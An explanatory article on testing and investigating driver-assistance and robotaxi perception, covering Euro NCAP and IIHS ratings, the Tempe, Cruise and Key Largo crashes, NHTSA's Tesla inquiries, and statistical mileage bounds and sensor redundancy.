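In 2026 Euro NCAP began to check speed-limit information on public roads as well as on the track, so its star ratings now include a measure closer to a perception failure rate. ETSC welcomed the change on behalf of European road-safety groups in *Euro NCAP* (2026). In the November 2026 round, the BMW X5 identified the limit correctly in 91% of cases on drives through Spain, Italy and France, according to ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026). Business Motoring's *AION, GEELY, Leapmotor achieve max rating under Euro NCAP regulations* gives an accuracy of 68% for the AION UT.

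A long drive past many signs gives a much better estimate of how reliably a car reads them than a few staged runs. But cars may use digital maps as well as cameras, so a correct speed limit doesn't prove that the camera read the sign. Temporary signs test the camera better because maps often don't include them. 24tv.ua's *Почему Euro NCAP начал жестко наказывать за сенсорные экраны в авто* reports that the Xpeng X9 failed to cope with temporary signs on a 2,000-kilometre drive across Europe.

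### Two kinds of test from the US insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, tests driver monitoring and crash prevention separately. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated only one of 14 driver-assistance systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings cover driver monitoring, alerts, emergency procedures and system design, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). A poor rating is good reason to worry about inattentive drivers, but it isn't evidence that the system fails to detect trucks.

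The crash-prevention test, which uses a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets, is more relevant to perception. More than 70% of the 85 models from 2025 earned a good or acceptable rating, and IIHS reports more than 77% so far for 2026 models. The test covers automatic emergency braking, and its results may not apply to driver assistance. Dongchedi found that some cars that had passed its earlier emergency-braking tests did worse with assistance switched on.

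### Tuning to a known test

When testing organisations publish their methods, carmakers can check the results and find out what they need to improve. But a carmaker that knows the targets, speeds and timing can also improve its score without making the car much safer. It could train its detector on thousands of images of the standard dummy car, which might do little to help it recognise an overturned lorry. This can happen without cheating, because engineers with limited time will work on the cases that count towards the score.

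Carmakers benefit considerably from passing. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla Model Y becomes first vehicle to pass NHTSA's eight-point ADAS test* reports that when NHTSA added pass/fail driver-assistance tests to its consumer ratings, it announced the first model to pass them, a later release of the 2026 Tesla Model Y.

Carmakers also take part in Euro NCAP's preparations. They are supposed to predict how the car will perform at each speed, and a car whose maker sends no prediction is tested in every scenario. For one test of an unresponsive driver, Euro NCAP recommends that makers of systems limited to certain roads mark the test track as a motorway on the test car, because the system might otherwise refuse to start. This is sensible, but it gives the test car information about the track that a customer's car wouldn't have.

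The rise in IIHS's crash-prevention ratings, which IIHS calls fast progress, could reflect better detection in general, better detection of the specific targets used in the tests, or a different mix of models. IIHS could check whether the improvement extends beyond those targets by running some of the cars that did well against a trailer or motorcycle it had not announced in advance.

Dongchedi's boar test had the advantage that carmakers had little reason to prepare for it, but repeat tests will lose that advantage. Dongchedi said it expected Chinese brands to reduce the risks in its urban scenarios through software updates. If a car passes the same test after an update, its software may handle the hazard in general or only the version tested.

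Tongji University in Shanghai has built a track where dozens of computer-controlled road users react to the car under test. City News Service's *Tongji University Unveils World's First Cloud-Controlled Autonomous Driving Test System* reports that the university considers pre-programmed scenarios with soft dummies too limited for automated driving. Reactive traffic is harder to prepare for, but it makes cars harder to compare because each car creates a different situation. Testers could use fixed scenarios for comparison and keep a few changing ones secret.

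### What a pass is worth

A failed run can be much more informative than a successful one. If each of the 26 cars in Dongchedi's urban test would hit a child in only one of 10,000 such encounters, the chance of seeing any collisions in 26 runs would be about 0.3%. Dongchedi saw 11 collisions, and although uneven timing might explain some of them, many of these systems must fail far more often than once in 10,000 such encounters.

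The test proves much less about the 15 cars that avoided the child dummies. A car that hits a child in one encounter out of five would still pass a single run 80% of the time, and no one would call such a car safe. Avoiding the dummy once is a minimum requirement, and a buyer can reasonably reject a car that fails it.

More runs would narrow the uncertainty about each scenario, but they wouldn't produce a crash rate for ordinary driving. Dongchedi gave a boar the same weight as a stopped car, although most drivers meet far more stopped cars than boars. Converting Dongchedi's results into crashes per mile would require knowing how often each hazard occurs, how its speed and timing vary, and how often the human driver intervenes in time.

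## Crash and defect investigations

Dongchedi's video couldn't show whether the Leapmotor that drove into a truck had failed to detect the truck or had detected it and kept going. After a serious crash on a public road, investigators can often find out, because they have legal access to the car's record of what it detected. They can also question engineers under oath and read what the company wrote about a weakness before the crash.

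### What legal power adds

In the United States, much of this evidence comes from two federal agencies and the courts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes to prevent similar ones. It doesn't assign blame, and the law bars its crash reports from lawsuits for damages. NHTSA investigates whether a whole model or software system has a safety defect, which can lead to a recall. In a lawsuit, the people suing can obtain documents and testimony from the manufacturer, and a jury may decide whether it is liable.

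NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, gives an idea of how far these powers reach. It concerns crashes in poor visibility with FSD switched on. For each crash, Tesla has to supply the software version, the car's logs, any video and a recreation of what the dashboard would have displayed. NHTSA also asks about two versions of the software meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly. For each version, it wants to know the threshold for raising an alarm, how often the software was right and wrong, and how much of its training data showed fog, glare or dust.

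NHTSA also asked for the internal emails, meeting notes and test records connected with "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already handed over. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A track test could measure how drivers respond to the new alert, but it could not show why Tesla made the change.

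Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Fines for a single violation would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum, so a possible court order or recall is probably a stronger incentive for a company of Tesla's size. Much of the reply may stay confidential, like Tesla's earlier answers in the inquiry.

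### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system, which used lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A human operator sat behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timed record of how the software classified Herzberg and predicted her path.

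| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
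| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. It needed about 48 metres to stop on a dry road, including one second to react, according to the formula that Vassilev and colleagues used. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

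The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That alone need not have caused a collision, since a car should also avoid bicycles and unknown objects. The more serious flaw was that the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Without those positions, it couldn't determine that Herzberg was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Piazzoni and colleagues found a similar failure in simulation, where a perfect detector didn't help once the tracker had lost the link between an object's detections in successive frames.

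At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken emergency braking. Uber was worried that false detections would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any emergency response. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause but got no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

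Removing the pause alone would have made little difference, because Uber also limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed only to about 35 mph. The software needed to recognise the danger at least a second earlier, but errors in classification and prediction prevented this.

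Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the braking with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, though they might not have at night.

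The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction. She had been looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. The board listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Classifying crashes by official probable cause would put this one under driver distraction and leave out the evidence about the software in the logs.

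Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake even if braking can only soften a collision. Uber said the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is good evidence that Uber fixed the fault in this situation, but much weaker evidence that the software can handle pedestrians who behave differently, because the engineers already knew how this crash had happened.

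### San Francisco: a pedestrian lost after the impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The main technical account of the crash comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Its 86-page redacted report was published with a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise had told regulators (Koopman, 2024).

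Exponent found no perception failure before the first collision. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian up to that point. It also detected that the other car had hit her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, and that it slowed only slightly, a fraction of a second before reaching her. According to Smart Cities Dive, it hit her at 18.6 mph.

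The perception errors came after the car hit the woman. According to Fox Business's summary of Exponent's findings, the software failed to detect where she was and misjudged both which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. Because of these errors, the car kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop. Pulling over is reasonable after another vehicle clips the car's side, but any movement is dangerous after a frontal collision with a person.

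The car therefore moved because it had misperceived the situation, but planning was also at fault. The software had tracked a pedestrian until just before the collision and then lost her. A person who disappears from view right in front of a car is probably still there. A cautious planner would have kept the car still until it had located her, even if the detector no longer reported her. An attentive human driver would probably have done so, and Exponent concluded that a human would have performed better.

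Testing the detector on ordinary street scenes would probably not have revealed this problem, because those scenes rarely include someone pressed against the car or underneath it. Developers have to think of that situation before they can collect images of it.

The public might have learned much less without regulators. On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. The agency said it did so partly because Cruise had not disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise says it hired Quinn Emanuel and Exponent after the suspension. A judge at California's public utilities commission then ordered Cruise to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its proposed settlement.

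Exponent was working for Cruise, whose software had failed, and outsiders can't check the redacted passages. But its findings are unfavourable enough to Cruise that they are hard to dismiss as a defence of the client.

### Key Largo: detected without braking

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe with two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

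Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file called a collision snapshot, which recorded what the cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion after Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company probably also deleted the copy in its central database. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted.

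The families' lawyers spent years trying to obtain the file from Tesla. In 2024 they recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. He found the key data within minutes, using a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents.

The hacker used the data to produce an annotated video for the jury. One frame shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away, and a later one shows a pedestrian detected at about 116 feet (35 metres). As the car got closer, its planned path ran straight through the parked Tahoe. The perception system had therefore detected the vehicle and at least one of the people, but the car did not brake for them.

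McGee's use of the accelerator may explain part of this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot's cruise control restricted the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the pedal, which can override automatic braking. The parties disagreed about which functions remained active.

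If the car first detected the Tahoe at 52 metres, it had 1.9 seconds left at 62 mph. By the formula that Vassilev and colleagues used, which includes one second to react, stopping takes about 81 metres from 62 mph and 48 metres from 45 mph, the cruise-control limit. At that limit, the car could just have stopped in time. Even at 62 mph, full braking after half a second would have reduced the impact speed to about 32 mph.

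Tesla argued that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and blamed McGee alone (Fortune, 2025). Its lawyer told the jury that the video helped Tesla because it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The 1.9 seconds in the video give a human driver little time to react, so this argument depends on whether McGee could have seen the stop sign, the flashing light or the Tahoe from farther away. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025).

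Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" with the missing file but had not hidden anything. Thadani and Siddiqui reported that Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the file intentionally and ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it. But Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* later reported that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

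In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the car wasn't defective, that McGee alone caused the crash, and that evidence about the missing data had prejudiced the jury. The judge refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

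Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July 2026 the attorneys general of those states asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, which would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which leads a group of business associations supporting Tesla, lists the case as pending. The Chamber objects to a legal duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry.

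The verdict doesn't show whether the detector failed. An expert for the families alleged defects in the driver monitoring, the cruise control and Tesla's decision to let Autopilot run on roads outside its operating domain. The jury also considered whether Tesla had warned drivers enough. A jury could accept several of these claims and still believe that the cameras had worked well. The recovered file is better evidence about perception than the verdict, whatever the appeals court decides.

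### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's defect investigations look beyond individual crashes like these three for a fault that many cars share. In October 2024, the agency opened an inquiry into crashes in which Teslas had been using FSD in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The inquiry initially covered four crashes and an estimated 2.4 million cars.

Tesla began to remove radar from its driver assistance in 2021 and rely on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that system works.

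On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

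The car's perception system missed a vehicle and also failed to detect that its own sensing had degraded, so the driver had no reason to take over. The second failure may be more dangerous, because a driver who is warned in time can compensate for a missed detection.

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though it wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. By that analysis, at least six would probably have happened anyway. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

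In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that the system "can operate in all conditions". In its July letter, NHTSA asked for the tests behind the photon-counting claim and required Tesla to state whether Musk's post and 14 other examples of its publicity were accurate. Transport Topics reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions about the upgraded inquiry.

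One request concerns the tradeoff between false alarms and missed detections, which applies to every detector. NHTSA asked Tesla to list the changes it had made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and to say whether they had led to more missed detections. If they had, the logs could show that some of these crashes resulted from those changes. The request doesn't establish that Tesla accepted more missed detections in exchange for less unnecessary braking.

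CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (September 2026) and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) both described the inquiry as continuing, and neither mentioned a recall arising from it. Tesla's separate 2023 recall of about 2 million cars was meant to make sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot, and was not presented as a way to improve object detection.

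### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's recall over school buses involved cars with no human driver who could correct an error. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses about 20 times. Waymo updated the software and in December 2025 recalled roughly 3,000 vehicles, but the district reported more violations after the update. NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

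Waymo said that in Atlanta the bus had partly blocked a driveway the company's car was leaving, and that neither the bus's lights nor its stop sign was visible from the car's angle. By that account, the car had detected the bus, since it steered around it, but not the signals that made passing illegal. A more cautious planner could still have avoided the violation by treating a stationary school bus with children around it as a good reason to wait.

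The public record doesn't show whether the Austin cases had the same cause. A car that slows for a bus and then passes it has evidently detected a large vehicle. It may have failed to recognise the flashing lights and stop arm, which would be a perception fault, or recognised them and wrongly proceeded, which would be a planning fault. Waymo could show which fault occurred in each case by publishing whether and when the software registered the lights and stop arm. The violations continued after the first update, which suggests that the cause was harder to correct than Waymo had expected, or that there was more than one.

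The same ambiguity affects NHTSA's separate inquiry into FSD and traffic violations, which covers 2.9 million Teslas and began in October 2025 with more than 50 reports. A bystander who sees a car run a red light can't tell whether it missed the light, assigned it to the wrong lane or failed to obey it.

### How investigators' cases differ from ordinary driving

An investigation can establish a design fault from a single crash. The Uber test car that crashed in Tempe discarded an object's history whenever the system reclassified the object. Uber's other Volvo test cars used the same system, so they had the same fault. But investigators rarely have the data needed to estimate how often a fault causes a crash.

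Crash and defect investigations mostly study cases in which someone was harmed. With driver assistance, that usually means both the software and the driver failed. Suppose one system misses a stopped vehicle once in 1,000 encounters, and its drivers correct 99% of the misses. Another misses one in 10,000, but its drivers have become complacent and correct only 90%. Each system causes one crash per 100,000 encounters, so investigators who see only the crashes can't tell that the first system misses stopped vehicles ten times as often.

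The nine Tesla crashes also can't be converted into a crash rate without knowing how many miles the cars drove on FSD in fog and glare. Three million cars might drive through these conditions on FSD so often that nine crashes represent a very low rate, or their drivers might usually switch FSD off, which would make the rate much higher. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, separated by driving mode and model. This would help, but the request doesn't separate fog from clear weather.

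The full count may be higher than nine because Tesla's crash data has gaps. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Exposure can be hard to measure even with good records. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, but the NTSB report includes no figure for how often someone crossed the road in front of a car at night away from a crosswalk. If this almost never happened, the 50,000 trips provided very little evidence about whether the cars could handle it.

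Many findings arrive long after the software has changed. NTSB adopted its Tempe report 20 months after the crash. The Key Largo verdict took more than six years, and the appeal is still pending. Exponent's report on Cruise appeared in under four months, probably because Cruise needed it to regain regulators' trust and already had the data. The low-visibility inquiry is taking longer. Millions of cars still use FSD, and their owners can't learn from the inquiry whether to trust it in fog this winter.

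Crash data may also become harder to get. The hacker who recovered the Key Largo file told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the same data from a crash today. If so, families would depend more on what the company chooses or is forced to hand over.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but that they had not independently confirmed this. The crash resembles the collisions with emergency vehicles that led Feldman and colleagues to study flashing lights. Investigators could use the car's logs to check whether FSD was driving, whether it detected the patrol car, and whether it tried to wake the driver.

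## How many miles or encounters would prove a system safe

Calculating a crash rate from NHTSA's nine low-visibility crashes requires knowing how many miles the cars drove. A developer that logs all its test driving can calculate its own rate, but fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car will usually drive millions of miles without one.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a failure in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is:

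(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

As with the three passes in the car park, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the car would have had at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

Three million miles without a failure therefore support a claim of at most one failure per million miles. The formula works for encounters too. If a car stops for a child dummy 3,000 times in a row, the results support a claim of at most one collision per 1,000 such encounters.

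The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. At 99% it becomes 4.6, and at 50% only 0.7.

### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths on US roads. The rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that automated vehicles are no worse, a developer would need this many miles without a death:

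*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's much larger fleet covers such distances faster, but with passengers already on board. Testing the rates of less serious events takes far less driving. If the same fleet had no reported injuries, it could show in two months that it matched the human injury rate. For reported crashes, it would need one month without any.

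Even a safe system could easily fail the test for deaths, which requires driving 275 million miles without one. A system exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing. The chance is 22% for a system with half the human death rate and 74% for one with a tenth of it.

A developer could instead plan a longer test that allows one death, which takes about 435 million miles, but it has to choose that test before it starts. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn that extending a failed test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If a developer planned a test that allows no deaths but would extend it to 435 million miles after one, a system no safer than humans would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

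### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

Most people would want automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers. Suppose a system's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the system about 43. But a count of 43 has a standard deviation of about 6.6 from chance alone. The margin of error at 95% confidence is therefore about 11 deaths, as large as the expected difference, so a test of that length would have only an even chance of showing that the system is safer.

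Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance that would give the system an 80% chance. If *H* is the human death rate per mile and *λ* is the system's, then:

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real improvement at 80%. Proving a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles. The difference between the rates is squared, so smaller improvements take far more driving. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

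| What the developer wants to show at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than humans, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than humans, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

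Stricter targets also lengthen the zero-failure test. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) starts from a higher human death rate, 1.42 per 100 million miles. It sets the target at half that rate and doubles the required mileage as a safety factor, which gives 844 million miles.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, assumes that society would accept only one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate, and puts the necessary distance at about 30 billion miles. That distance is too short for 95% confidence, because a system exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of covering it without a death. Under the 3/*n* rule, 95% confidence requires 90 billion miles without a death.

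The human death rate is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock treated it as known, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A developer that spent 12 years matching the 2013 rate might find that the human rate had fallen further in the meantime, partly because of better cars.

### Representative roads and independent crashes

All these figures apply only if the test miles resemble the miles that customers will drive. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) report in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that German roads overall had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, while motorways had only 1.1. A system that drove only on motorways and was as safe there as human drivers would therefore look nearly four times as safe as the average driver.

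Even a test on a representative mix of roads and weather provides little evidence about rare conditions. If 1% of the 275 million death-free miles were in fog, the system would have driven only 2.75 million miles in those conditions. The upper limit on its death rate in fog would be 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the human average. A detector that misses nearly everything in fog could pass the overall test if fog is rare enough.

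The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this may not hold on real roads, although they consider the model a useful approximation. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so one snowstorm or unfamiliar road layout could cause several crashes in a day. If deaths came in batches of five, a record with no deaths would set a limit on the rate of batches, and the developer would need five times as many miles, nearly 1.4 billion, to set the same limit on the rate of deaths.

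### Pooling miles from earlier versions

Manufacturers update their software so often that a single version is unlikely to drive 275 million miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing even one line of the planning code restarts the count, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. If every change restarted the count, a developer that kept improving its software would never finish the test.

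A developer can pool the miles if it can show that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version drove *n*₁ miles and the new one *n*₂, both without a failure. If the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, its upper limit is 3/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), as if it had driven all the miles itself. If the developer can show only that the new version is at most *k* times as bad, each old mile counts as 1/*k* of a mile:

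upper limit = 3 / (*n*₁/*k* + *n*₂)

With 200 million miles driven by the old version and 75 million by the new one, the limit is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles if the new version is no worse than the old. If it might be twice as bad, the limit rises to 1.7.

Zhao and colleagues point to existing statistical models that use "no worse than" claims in this way. Establishing such a claim is the hard part. Developers commonly replay recorded sensor data through new software, and Betschinske and colleagues accept that a validated replay can replace a new road test after each software change. It can't replace one after the sensors change, because a camera's resolution and mounting position both affect what the software detects.

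Replay is also better evidence for a new detector than for a new planner, because a new planner's steering would change what the cameras capture. Even for a detector, the Passat experiments showed that error on recorded data does not reliably predict how well a car drives. A developer therefore needs some new driving and has to allow for mistakes in the comparison. If the comparison has a 10% chance of approving a worse version, confidence in the pooled limit could fall from 95% to 85%.

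A developer that pools its miles must also count all the failures that occurred over them. It may want to delete a crash from the record after fixing the fault, but the fix might cover only that one situation, as Uber's could have after the Tempe crash. Some statistical models extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers remove faults. Zhao and colleagues caution that these models can be seriously wrong, especially for highly reliable software.

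The number of faults removed is no better a guide. A study of large IBM systems, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found that over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers could fix hundreds of such faults and hardly change the failure rate.

### Multiplying the failure rates of two sensors

Testing the perception system separately would also take a very large amount of data. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images would be needed to show directly that perception failures cause acceptably few deaths. Under their most favourable assumptions, the number was 1.5 trillion. Labelling them by hand at the German minimum wage would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

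Redundancy appears to reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 10,000, and the car brakes if either detects something. If the two fail independently, they both miss the same object once in 100 million cases. Confirming that rate directly with 95% confidence would take about 300 million cases without a joint miss. Testing each channel separately takes only about 30,000 cases without a miss, or slightly more to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

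In Mobileye's published design, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent subsystems to detect any one object, which also makes each subsystem easier to validate. They say their method of combining the sensors can meet the target of one death per billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of a billion. Simple multiplication gives a similar figure. If two independent subsystems each fail in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and showing that rate for one subsystem takes about 95,000 hours without a failure.

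Weast (2020), writing for Intel, which then owned Mobileye, made the related argument in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that one sensor's accuracy means little outside the design of the whole system. He reasoned that redundancy and different types of sensor can reduce the chance of a sensing failure.

### When both sensors fail for the same reason

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the other channel, such as thick fog or an object that neither network met in training. The chance that both miss an object becomes:

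0.01 × 1/10,000 + (0.99 × 1/10,000)² ≈ 1 in 1 million

That is a hundred times the rate for independent channels. Shared failures account for almost all of the total, so eliminating every independent failure would lower it by only about 1%.

Gottschalk and colleagues express the same problem with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if the two channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. When each channel has the same small failure rate *p*:

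chance that both fail ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

For the pair to perform almost as well as independent channels, *ρ* has to be much smaller than *p*. In their experiments it was much too large. They trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters, and the correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71. Training the two networks on different images reduced it to 0.58, while changing the network's design made almost no difference. On small colour photographs the correlation fell from about 0.73 to 0.65.

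Training the networks specifically to make different mistakes could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Showing them three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a crude imitation of different sensors, worked better, but their errors were still far from independent. A real camera and lidar differ much more than these toy sensors, so their correlation could be far lower, but the experiments show that a developer can't just assume independence.

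Redundancy is meant to reduce the testing a system needs, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation between the two channels' failures takes roughly as many cases as testing the whole system directly. The direct evidence of a shared cause is a case in which both channels fail, and such cases are rare. Engineers can reduce the number of cases needed by looking for shared causes in the design, but this requires access to the software, and they may miss some causes.

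The shared cause can lie outside the sensors. In the Tempe crash, it was the tracking and prediction software, which took input from all of the Uber car's sensors.

The benefit of redundancy also depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor detects an object, it will brake for the false detections of both. If it brakes only when both detect an object, it will brake needlessly in fewer cases, but it will miss any object that either sensor misses. Two sensors that each miss one object in 10,000 will then together miss about two in 10,000, which is worse than using one sensor.

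### The case for cameras alone

Supporters of camera-only systems such as Tesla's can argue that the software never has to choose between conflicting camera and radar readings. The developer can also put all its data, computing power and engineering time into camera perception. If a large fleet sends back enough images of unusual trailers, the camera network may learn to detect them, which would reduce the benefit of a second sensor.

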